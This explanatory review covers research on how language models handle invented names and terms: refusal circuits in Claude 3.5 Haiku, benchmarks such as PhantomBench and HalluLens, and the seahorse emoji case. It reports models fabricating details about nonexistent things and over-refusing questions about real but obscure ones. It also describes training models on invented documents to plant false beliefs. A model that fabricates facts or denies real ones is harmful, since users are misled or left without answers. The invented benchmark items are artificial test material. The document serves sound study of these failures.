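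For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the arrows run from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to "Austin". The graph describes the copy, so it gives only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues test such hypotheses by changing features in Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### Declining by default

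Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. Michael Batkin is a made-up name, but a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport, so some sport is a sensible prediction. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure of that name.

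The graph for the start of that apology contains two competing paths. In one, sports-related features make the name of a sport more likely. The other, which is stronger, runs through a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features. These are active when the assistant lacks the information to reply or questions one of the user's assumptions. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant activate this group directly, so it is on by default.

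Unfamiliar-name features further strengthen the default refusal. These features respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. The Jordan features activated others that mark a known entity or a known answer, and these suppressed the refusal. The model then answered "basketball," with support from both the Jordan features and a general path activated by the word "sport."

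If this account is right, switching on the known-answer features in the question about Batkin should remove the refusal and leave only the general path towards naming a sport. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. They also suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, and Haiku sometimes gave one-word answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

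Contrary to the account's prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, although a comparable change had made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a famous player. The interventions that did work generally needed strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results on Gemma are a reason to take that seriously, since they found a signal that had a large effect at extreme strength but little within its normal range.

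The method has given its developers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose to publish the successes. They describe these as existence proofs, which show that the mechanism operates in these examples but leave open whether it operates elsewhere. The published examples of this circuit concern four people.

Other models may have no such default, or may override it almost every time. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two small models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. The Llama model refused 62.9 percent of the questions and the Qwen model 1.7 percent.

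### When the author is familiar and the paper is not

The same circuit can also explain a fabrication. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The guess was reasonable, but it still needs explaining, because Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper when they asked the same thing about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

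In the Batson case, none of the known-answer features was active, and Haiku refused by default, with support from two features for unfamiliar names. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features, Haiku invented an answer, and the effect grew as they turned the features up. In the Karpathy case, several known-answer and known-entity features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually refused.

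Haiku probably recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal even though it could not recall a paper of his. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit tracks what the model can recall or only makes a plausible guess from who is named. The Karpathy error better fits a guess based on the name.

A model may contain better information about its own errors than its refusals reflect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a probe that used Llama's hidden states to predict when the model would fail to give a right answer. The probe did better than predictions from the question's text alone. About 83 percent of that advantage remained after the refused questions were removed, so the hidden states helped separate right answers from wrong ones even among the questions Llama answered.

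Recognising an author is weak evidence of whether a particular work exists, because an author can be familiar from interviews, lectures and news stories while one of their minor papers has left almost no trace in the training text. Suppose a user asks about two titles under Karpathy's name, one a real but little-read paper and the other an invention. His name is equally familiar in both questions, so it cannot help the model tell them apart. The model would have to base a denial on how well its training text covers papers like these.

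Recognising the title as well does not settle who wrote it. Karpathy exists and so does the ImageNet paper, but nothing by that title is his. The signal can mislead in the other direction too. Batson has written papers, so if Haiku had gone from not recognising him to saying that no such papers exist, the denial would have been false. (Invented references are common in actual use, and a later section takes them up.)

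### From "can't answer" to "does not exist"

Haiku abstains by default. Its reply about Batkin ended with the caveat that it could not state "which sport, if any, he plays", which leaves open whether he exists. The circuit provides no basis for a stronger claim, because it handles Batkin, who is invented, in much the same way as Batson, a co-author of the study.

The "can't answer" features are also active both when the assistant lacks information and when it corrects a user's premise, so they do not distinguish an abstention from a denial. The graph for Batkin covers only the beginning of "I apologize", which could open either kind of reply. The refusal direction that Galeone and colleagues used in Gemma 2 2B mixes the two as well, because they built it from words that often open a refusal, including "No", "doesn't" and "cannot".

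To deny that something exists, rather than just decline to answer, a model needs an estimate of how completely it can recall things of that kind. A model that can recall every US president would have grounds to deny that one was called Batkin, but not to deny that a minor-league player was. Nothing in the published graphs looks like such an estimate.

Another possibility is that models have a separate internal signal that something is not real. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the words that become prominent at each layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when it processes text about real and invented things. Phi-2 gave the real figure of 3,724 metres when asked to complete a sentence about the height of Mount Cook. For the invented Mount Silverhorn, it gave about 2,800 metres with nearly the same confidence. The prominent words for Mount Cook included "volcano" and "climbers", whereas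 those for Mount Silverhorn were only numbers in a plausible range.

The comparison found only a lack of facts about the invented mountain, not a "hallucination flag". A real mountain that Phi-2 knew nothing about would presumably look the same. The method cannot detect weak signals, though, so it could have missed a flag.

### Scoring real, fictional and made-up things

A more direct test comes from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to give a model a chosen belief by training it on invented documents. The researchers wanted to know whether this training also damages the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, so they needed to measure how strongly a model treats various things as real.

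They classified 146 people, AI systems, companies, places and objects as real, fictional or made-up. The 50 real ones include Marie Curie, Lake Baikal and penicillin. The 49 fictional ones come from well-known stories and include Sherlock Holmes, Narnia and the company Cyberdyne Systems. They invented the other 47, such as Joriel Pansk, Brindlemoor and Orrenhaus Labs, and searched the web to check that nothing by those names existed.

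For each entity, they asked questions such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?", began the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

score = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

They adjusted the probabilities for the length of each ending, then averaged the score over seven wordings and several sets of background instructions. A score of 100 percent means the model strongly prefers "real". The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B before any training on invented documents.

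| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Marie Curie and others: Qwen 93, Llama 95 | None tested |
| Not real | Sherlock Holmes and others: Qwen 8, Llama 8 | Orrenhaus Labs and others: Qwen 6, Llama 17 |

The left-hand column shows that these models use more than familiarity to judge what is real. Harry Potter is as familiar as almost anyone, yet Qwen gave him a 1 percent chance of being real. The training text contains a great deal about Harry Potter, and much of it makes clear that he is a character, so the model can recall that he is fictional just as it recalls that Paris is in France.

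No text describes Orrenhaus Labs, so the models' low scores for it must come from something other than text about it. The models might detect that the name is invented, or they might answer "fictional" whenever they recognise nothing. Telling these apart would require scores for real things the models don't recognise. Nutter and colleagues tested only famous real entities, which suited their purpose but leaves this question open.

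The scores also depend on the question's wording. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept those that clearly separated real things from unreal ones. They dropped the one closest to a plain denial, which asked whether the entity was "something that actually exists", with "exists" and "does not exist" as the endings. It separated the classes by only 13 points. They also dropped five entities, four of them made-up, that Llama misclassified or nearly misclassified. These choices make sense for a test meant to detect damage, but they may make the models look better at spotting unreal things than they are.

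The question also doesn't allow a model to abstain. With most wordings, the two permitted endings together typically had less than 5 percent of the probability, so the model would usually have continued differently. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models finish the sentence freely and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each reply treated the thing as real. Among replies that took a position, 1 to 4 percent of the original Qwen model's and 6 to 11 percent of Llama's treated made-up things as real.

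Those figures leave out replies that took no position. The judge's instructions were to mark phrases such as "not a widely recognized entity" as unknown, because being obscure is different from not existing. That distinction is right, but without the abstentions, the figures do not show how often a model would deny that something exists when it could say that it does not know.

### Whether "not real" has its own representation

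Nutter and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internals to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, such as Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They applied the probes to four statements about each entity: that it exists in the real world, that it is fictional, that it exists in reality, fiction or legend, and that it exists in none of these. They reversed the scores of the two negative statements and averaged all four. In Qwen, real things averaged 76, fictional ones 52 and made-up ones 45.

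The choice of statements would put fictional things in the middle even if familiarity had no effect. Sherlock Holmes does not exist in the real world and is fictional, which counts against him twice, but he does exist in fiction, which counts for him twice. A perfect probe would therefore give him 50, Marie Curie 100, and a made-up name like Orrenhaus Labs about zero. Made-up things actually score 45, close to the score for fiction. The probe finds a real difference between Marie Curie and Sherlock Holmes, but only a small one between things that exist in stories and things that exist nowhere.

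The invented documents described an AI model called PRISM-4 and its maker, Nexus Research, neither of which exists. After training on them, Qwen and Llama treated both as real, as intended, but they also began to accept as real unrelated things that the documents never mentioned. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. They could reduce it by grafting, which means training a copy of the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting parameter changes to the chat model.

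| Average score | Before training | After training the chat model | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fictional | 8 | 52 | 30 |
| Qwen, made-up | 6 | 59 | 23 |
| Llama, fictional | 8 | 43 | 14 |
| Llama, made-up | 17 | 71 | 29 |

Scores for real things barely changed. When the chat model was the one trained, scores for made-up things rose more than scores for fictional ones in both models, and the difference was larger in Llama. This is consistent with a model rejecting Sherlock Holmes partly because of facts it learned about him, and rejecting Orrenhaus Labs because of a weaker presumption against unfamiliar names. But scores for both classes rose a lot, so the two kinds of rejection probably have something in common.

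Nutter and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from disturbing what the model learned when its developers trained it to be a chatbot. If so, the presumption against unfamiliar names may come partly from chat training, much as Haiku's default refusal depends on it being in the assistant role.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sixteen models have separate directions for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Statements of the third kind used newly invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so their direction could mark statements about things that do not exist or just statements with unfamiliar words.

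*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes a test in which 21 models judged true statements after reading 100 statements about either fictional or newly invented things. The statements about invented things generally made the models stop accepting more of the true statements they had previously accepted, often more than half. Neither the fictional nor the invented things exist, and the most obvious difference between them is that the fictional ones are familiar.

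Better matching of real and unreal things would help only if it included familiarity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a similar score and pairs each unreal thing with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river, so the score does not merely reflect the topic. But a famous river and an invented one would still differ in how familiar they are to the model.

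Galeone and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison in Gemma 2 2B. They took a direction that detects invented names, turned it 15 degrees towards the one that produces refusals, and steered the model with the result. The model then refused 60 percent of questions about plausible inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13 percent. It wrongly refused only about 2 percent of questions about real things, including some they had chosen for being obscure. But one of those obscure questions asks for the capital of Nauru, which is a well-documented country.

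Josh Batson would be a harder test, at least for Haiku, because he exists but the model could not recall anything he had written. If a model consistently scored people like him as more real than people like Joriel Pansk, and the sound of the names did not explain the difference, that would be good evidence that it represents "not real" separately from "not known".

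## A test with 62,000 invented terms and names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how language models respond to things that do not exist. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, covers 62,411 invented terms and names. For comparison, they also asked models the same kinds of question about some 4,200 real things, roughly half of them common and half very rare.

### Inventing terms and names by program

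A program builds the invented terms from real ones in medicine, science and law. It splits words at familiar prefixes and suffixes and joins the beginning of one to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" produce "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with these blends or with words from other terms. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Other results include "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea".

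Entities need a different method, because the names of conferences, elections and battles tend to combine a stock phrase with something specific. The program counts short word sequences in lists of real names and treats the frequent ones, such as "Methods in" and "Battle for", as stock phrases. It then attaches rarer words to them to make names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

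Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They discarded any candidate that appeared there, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but the categories in its table add up to 25,510, and only that figure fits the total. Nearly half of the items are medical terms.

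Two people rated a sample of the invented items alongside rare real ones. They found the invented terms about as plausible and as specific as the real ones, but the invented entities less specific. Some of these entities, like "Hama Battle of Fort", are visibly scrambled, which probably makes them easier to reject than a name a user has misremembered.

### The benchmark's own inference from absence

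Jung and Gonen conclude that 62,411 things do not exist because a search failed to find them. This inference is safer for them than for a model that fails to recognise a name in a user's question, because users mostly ask about real things, whereas a program that shuffles words seldom produces the name of one. Suppose that one in twenty of the program's combinations is real and that Dolma contains 90 percent of those. By the coverage formula, about one in 200 of the items not found in Dolma would exist, or about 330 in total, which is too few to affect an average much.

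Dolma ends in 2023, though, so the search could not find a festival founded in 2024 or a drug named that year. Jung and Gonen acknowledge this, and also that a term may exist without appearing in the corpus. An exact search also misses real things whose names differ slightly from the search term. One item is "Ava Tropical depression", and a Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in 2018. A model that replied with facts about the cyclone would be interpreting a garbled name rather than inventing a storm.

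It is not always clear what it means for a term to exist. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list of invented terms, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so any doctor would understand the phrase. People coin such combinations all the time. A model that explained the phrase from its parts would count as fabricating unless it made clear that it was guessing. Whether the Battle for Wagner took place is a much more definite question, so the results for entities are easier to interpret in this respect.

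### When the question takes the thing for granted

Jung and Gonen asked the models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it arose or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as abstaining or not, counting denials as abstentions. On a sample of 120 replies, its classifications agreed with human annotators' at least as well as a single annotator's did. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that did not abstain. For the existence question, these are mostly replies that the thing is real, with or without invented details.

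The six models that took the whole test fabricated an average of 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4 percent when asked what it means. The rates for questions about time and place fell in between, at about 22 and 29 percent. Averaged over all four questions, Gemma 3 12B fabricated 73.3 percent of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3 percent.

The table gives fabrication rates, in percent, for a subset of 1,060 invented terms on which Jung and Gonen tested more models.

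| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it arise? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to presupposition. "Does the term exist?" can be answered with a no, but "Where was it discovered?" assumes that somebody discovered it, and to reply well the model has to reject that assumption. The second question is also some evidence that the thing is real, since people rarely ask where something was discovered unless they have heard of it. A place name is also the natural continuation, as a sport was for Michael Batkin.

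The effect can be large. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 4 percent of the invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but it supplied a place for 73 percent of them. Such a model could catch many of its own fabrications by first checking whether the thing exists, though the check would also have to be reliable for things that are real but obscure.

Presupposition cannot explain everything in the table. "When did it arise?" assumes the term is real as much as "What does it mean?" does, but Llama 3.1 8B gave dates for only 1 percent of the terms, below the 14 percent it accepted as real when asked directly. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions leave more room for a plausible answer. They also found high rates when they asked about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other terms. A model can work out a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry"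 from the words, but not a date. To test presupposition more cleanly, researchers could ask for the same information with and without assuming that the thing exists, for instance "When was the Battle for Wagner?" and "Was there ever a Battle for Wagner, and if so, when?"

### Reasoning, larger and specialised models

Models did not reliably do better when they reasoned before answering, had more parameters, or had extra training in the relevant field.

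GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. They did well on the direct question but poorly on the others. GPT-OSS fabricated less at medium effort than at low effort, so more reasoning did not obviously increase fabrication. But at medium effort it often reached the length limit before replying, and it finished only about a quarter of its replies to questions about where a term arose. The fabrication rates cover only finished replies, so the two effort levels may not be comparable. Jung and Gonen also did not test the same model with reasoning on and off, and Gemma 3 12B, which they did not class as a reasoning model, did worse than either reasoning model.

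In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication generally fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event or other entity was located, the smallest model fabricated an answer 33 percent of the time, the 14-billion model 16 percent, and the 32-billion model 43 percent. Llama's rate on the same question rose from 4 percent at 8 billion parameters to 36 percent at 70 billion.

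Training for a specialist field gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical model, made up information about invented medical terms 47 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the general model Jung and Gonen tested it against. BioMistral fabricated more often than its general counterpart (76 versus 67 percent), and so did the legal model SaulLM (90 versus 64 percent).

One possible reason is that the invented names consist of real pieces, and a more knowledgeable model recognises more of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar author's name seemed to switch off the default refusal even when the model could not recall a paper. Half of an invented legal term might have a similar effect on a legal model. Nobody has traced this for the PhantomBench items, but results from another benchmark, *HalluLens*, are consistent with it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made some of its names by swapping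 the parts of real species and medicine names, and had language models invent others for businesses, events and products. All 13 models they tested accepted the recombined names more often than the others. GPT-4o treated 66 percent of the recombined names as real, compared with 19 percent of the others. The two sets cover different subjects, so familiar pieces may account for only part of the gap.

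Bang and colleagues checked their recombined names against databases rather than a general corpus. The medicine list has 250,000 entries and the taxonomic database more than 145,000. Biologists have named around two million species, so a name missing from the taxonomic database could still be real. The names are safe to use mainly because a recombined name is unlikely to match a real species by chance.

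### Newer models

Most models in the two benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025, so their fabrication rates are a poor guide to those of the leading models of late 2026. The more recent evidence comes from different tests.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names with a short description of each and asked which one they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. A model chose the invented name in one of the 684 pairs that combined an invented name with a real one it knew. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95 percent of the time.

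That is far better than any result in PhantomBench, but the task was also easier. It included "neither" as a possible answer, put a familiar name next to the invented one, and required no details. It resembled the direct question about existence, on which some of the older models already did well.

BullshitBench comes closer to measuring whether a model rejects a presupposition. Each question in this test, run by Arena, uses real terminology in a form that looks legitimate but makes no sense, and three models judge whether the reply clearly rejects the question, partly rejects it, or answers it with confidence. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to reject it more than 70 percent of the time. These questions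 are incoherent, but the improvement probably carries over to some extent to coherent questions about things that do not exist.

However, newer models do not always abstain more. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall without access to search and lets models abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less on this test than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!* puts Claude Fable 5 first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it should have abstained. The questions concern real facts, so these results bear on models' willingness to guess and not directly on how they handle invented names.

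Most people now use chatbots that can search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps these chatbots abstain on invented items, probably because the search finds nothing. But they point out that searches in languages other than English may find too little about real things, which could make a chatbot abstain on those as well.

### One score for abstentions and denials

PhantomBench cannot show how often models deny that something exists. Jung and Gonen told the judging model to count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, admits a lack of knowledge, points out a problem with the question, asks for context, or answers a revised question. "There is no such term" and "I don't know that term" would both count, so a model could get a perfect score by denying the existence of everything it did not recognise.

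In a follow-up analysis, Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into kinds: expressing uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and declining the particular question while assuming that the thing exists. Flat denials have no category and would most likely be counted as expressions of uncertainty, which include replies that the model "cannot confirm" the term's existence. This would hide the proportion of flat denials, which can be large. When Che and Li sorted Gemma 2 2B's refusals about real entities, about a third said that the entity did not exist or that the question's premise was wrong.

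HalluLens has a similar gap in its questions about real things. When a reply tries to correct the question, Bang and colleagues do not count it as a refusal. So if a model wrongly objects that the thing in the question does not exist, its reply counts as an attempted answer and presumably as a wrong one, along with wrong dates and names.

An abstention can also contain a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things. They checked these claims against the web and found something false or nonexistent in 11 of the 23 replies. So about one in six of the replies that counted as successes misinformed the user about something else. For example, when asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at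 Los Angeles airport on a particular day in 2017. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that declines a question often offers information on a related topic instead, and it may have learned just as little about that topic.

### Models that abstain on real things too

A model can score well on invented things by abstaining on everything. To check for this, Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented things and on common real ones, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more on the invented things, so their abstentions were selective. But the three that had fabricated least, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the common things than the other models did, so some of their success seems to come from abstaining more in general.

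In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked models about invented things and also asked them thousands of short questions generated from Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B treated only 13 percent of the invented things as real, but it also declined 83 percent of the Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o accepted 42 percent of the invented things and declined 4 percent of the Wikipedia questions. Mistral Nemo accepted 83 percent of the invented things and declined almost none of the Wikipedia questions.

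Bang and colleagues call the refusals false because Wikipedia was in the training text. That is a little harsh, since a model may retain nothing from an article it was trained on, in which case declining is right. Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the questions and still got nearly half of its attempted answers wrong.

Still, models differ in how well they tell real things from invented ones, as well as in how readily they answer. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet each declined 57 percent of the Wikipedia questions, but the Llama model accepted only 7 percent of the invented things, while the Claude model accepted 37 percent.

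### Invented things and rare real ones

The comparison with rare things matters more for denials. Jung and Gonen collected 2,193 real terms and entities that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma, such as little-known conferences and medical conditions. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real things, but only 0.322 with the rate for common things.

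Most models also abstained in similar ways for rare and invented things, with much the same mix of responses, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for context. When they abstained on common things, they more often assumed the thing existed and declined only the particular question, for instance because an abstract concept has no place of origin.

Jung and Gonen see this as useful for testing, because facts about rare things are hard to check and invented things could stand in for them. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a model to say reliably that something does not exist. If a model reacts to a rare disease much as it reacts to the invented "Convulorrhea", its reaction is little help in telling which of them exists. Training the model to say "there is no such thing" instead of "I don't know" would improve its replies about Convulorrhea, but it would also make the model deny the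 rare disease unless the training taught it to tell the two apart.

The correlation does not show that the rates are equal. A model that abstained on 80 percent of invented things and 40 percent of rare ones could fit a high correlation if other models showed a similar difference. The correlation for common things may be lower partly because most models rarely abstain on them, which leaves little variation to correlate. So models might still distinguish rare things from invented ones to a useful degree. Counting the flat denials among the replies about the 2,193 rare things would test this. Any such denial would be false. Jung and Gonen already have the replies, so they would only need to add one more category.

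### Measuring coverage

How often a denial would be false depends on coverage. Li and Shi measured something very close to coverage in a study of which people and projects models recognise. They asked 36 models to describe each of 4,685 real entities. Each prompt gave the name and a brief description, such as a person's job and field, and invited the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. Another model compared the replies with a reference text and counted a reply as recognition only if it included a true and specific fact that could not be inferred from the description. An entity's score, called NameRank, is the proportion of the 36 models that recognised it.

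The scores can go directly into the coverage formula. As in the earlier example, the right-hand column below assumes that 90 percent of the things people ask about are real and that 5 percent of invented ones seem familiar.

| Kind of thing | Average NameRank | Chance that an unrecognised one is real |
|---|---|---|
| People credited in the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 | 0.89 |
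| Working researchers | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| News events of 2021–2023, least-read tenth | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Named methods in machine learning | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Nobel laureates in physics since 2000 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

For most of these, denying that the thing exists because the name is unfamiliar would be wrong more often than right. Even for the Nobel laureates, it would be wrong about one time in six. The lack of a specific, correct fact is therefore weak evidence that a thing doesn't exist. Such a fact is excellent evidence that it does, since invented people and products scored about 0.01.

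The table probably understates the coverage of the best models. The 36 models include some small ones, and a model may recognize a name without being able to state a fact that the judge accepts. The averages also hide large differences within each kind. But anyone listed in an award list or a faculty directory is already better documented than most of the people, shops and clubs that users might ask about.

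Coverage does not closely follow importance or popularity. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. A website that tracked US visa appointments had nearly a million users at its peak but scored only 0.39, apparently because people passed on what it did without writing down its name. Computer scientists at American universities averaged 0.64 and those at Chinese universities 0.33, although the Chinese sample had only eight people. An inference that something would be famous if it were real would need to account for these patterns.

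For news, Li and Shi compared recognition with the number of times people read the event's Wikipedia article in the first year. Recognition rose from 0.61 for the least-read tenth of events to 0.95 for the most-read tenth. Peak readership mattered much more than how long interest lasted. Events from 2023 scored about 13 points lower than equally popular events from 2021, perhaps because people keep writing about an event for years. This is an example of the sufficient-interval condition, and it suggests that a training cutoff later than the event is not enough.

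Having read a name doesn't help a model much either. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report made its contributors findable as a group when it appeared in December 2024, and the GPT-5 system card did the same in August 2025. Li and Shi compared models whose training data ended before these dates with models whose data ended afterwards. The later models recognised more of everything, but their gain was smaller for these contributors than for established researchers. A name in a long list of contributors evidently leaves little that a model can recall, so Goldberg's receptivity condition fails.

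A model that could identify the gaps in its knowledge could allow for them. In the comparisons between pairs of names, the three models' rankings matched fairly well how many of the 36 models knew each name. But among the names a model did know, its ranking had almost no relation to how fully it had described them. The rankings from the three companies' models were much closer to one another than to each model's own performance. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect how famous a name is in general, not what each model can recall.

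When a model does not recognise a name, it cannot tell how famous that name is, so it would have to judge coverage from the description alone. Li and Shi asked about individual names, so their experiment does not show whether models can make that judgment.

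## The seahorse emoji and software packages: things with an official list

Emoji are one of the few kinds of thing with a complete list. The Unicode Consortium, a non-profit standards body, assigns a number called a code point to each character that phones and computers exchange, and it publishes a list of every emoji with each version of its standard. Anyone can therefore say without hedging that Unicode 18.0 has no seahorse emoji. Yet in 2025, several leading chatbots told users that there was one.

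### What the emoji list rules out

Under the Unicode Consortium's *Guidelines for Submitting Unicode® Emoji Proposals*, the Consortium can never remove an encoded emoji, because manufacturers build encoded emoji into their products. The newest version of the list therefore includes every emoji from earlier versions. People who clearly remember typing a seahorse cannot be remembering one that Unicode later withdrew.

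The list gains new entries. The Unicode Consortium's blog (2026) announced version 18.0 on September 16, 2026, with nine new emoji, including a lighthouse that will reach keyboards in 2027. A model trained earlier in the year might wrongly deny that there is a lighthouse emoji, and so might a user who looked for one on a phone. A seahorse could be added too. Unicode declined a proposal in 2018, but its guidelines allow a declined emoji to be reviewed again after four years. Nobody has made a serious attempt since, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026).

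The denial also has to be about Unicode. In July 2026 Matt Sephton, who researches the history of emoji, reported in *Long time no sea* (2026) that a Toshiba word processor from 1988 had a small seahorse among its built-in pictures, which the manual calls emoji. It takes the dragon's place in a row of zodiac animals, since the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". A 2025 news article, heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, had stated that a seahorse emoji never existed. That remains true of Unicode but not of emoji in general. (Very few of the people who remember a seahorse can have used that word processor, so the discovery probably doesn't explain their memory.)

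### What chatbots answered in 2025

When users asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, whether there was a seahorse emoji, it often answered yes, produced a different animal, corrected itself and tried again, sometimes going through dozens of symbols. Tangermann describes several such replies in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a unicorn and then a wave, apologised for being unable to display emoji reliably, and repeated that the standard set definitely contains a seahorse. Google's Gemini-based AI Mode correctly answered that there is no official seahorse emoji and that many people falsely remember one. heise also got correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI. Both had information about a blog post on the problem, so they had probably searched the web or been trained on more recent text.

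Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, wrote the post. According to nyxt's *Investigating Why LLMs Falsely Claim a Seahorse Emoji Exists*, Vogel asked several models for a yes or no, which they could give without writing any emoji, and they consistently gave the wrong answer.

Some of the wrong answers included details that anyone could check against Unicode's emoji list. In seahorse-bench, a hobby benchmark from September 2025, Kimi K2 gave four wrong animals, then wrote that there was no seahorse emoji. It went on to describe one that Unicode had supposedly added in 2023. In a looping reply that Artificial Analysis published, a model gave the code point U+1F9AB, which belongs to the beaver emoji.

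### Reading the layers with the logit lens

To see where the wrong animals come from, Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It relies on a model's last step, which converts the final hidden state into probabilities. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and compares it with the hidden state:

score of token t = uₜ · x

Here x is the hidden state after the last layer and uₜ is the stored list for token t. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Researchers call these scores logits, and a higher score makes a token more probable.

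The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, explains that this shows which tokens the model would favour if it produced its output at that point. Early layers often favour common words, middle layers may show partial guesses, and late layers usually settle on the token the model goes on to write.

Vogel thinks the model combines "seahorse" with "emoji" in its hidden state, much as it would combine "horse" with "emoji" before writing a horse emoji. According to Brian Huang, whom *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes, this combination should match the output for a seahorse emoji, but no such output exists, so the last step selects the closest one.

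If the hidden state is roughly the sum of a "seahorse" part and an "emoji" part, each token's score is roughly its match with the "seahorse" part plus its match with the "emoji" part. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score.

| Possible output | Match with "seahorse" | Match with "emoji" | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 5 | 6 | 11 | 66% |
| Tropical fish emoji | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24% |
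| The word "seahorse" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| Pizza emoji | 0 | 6 | 6 | less than 1% |

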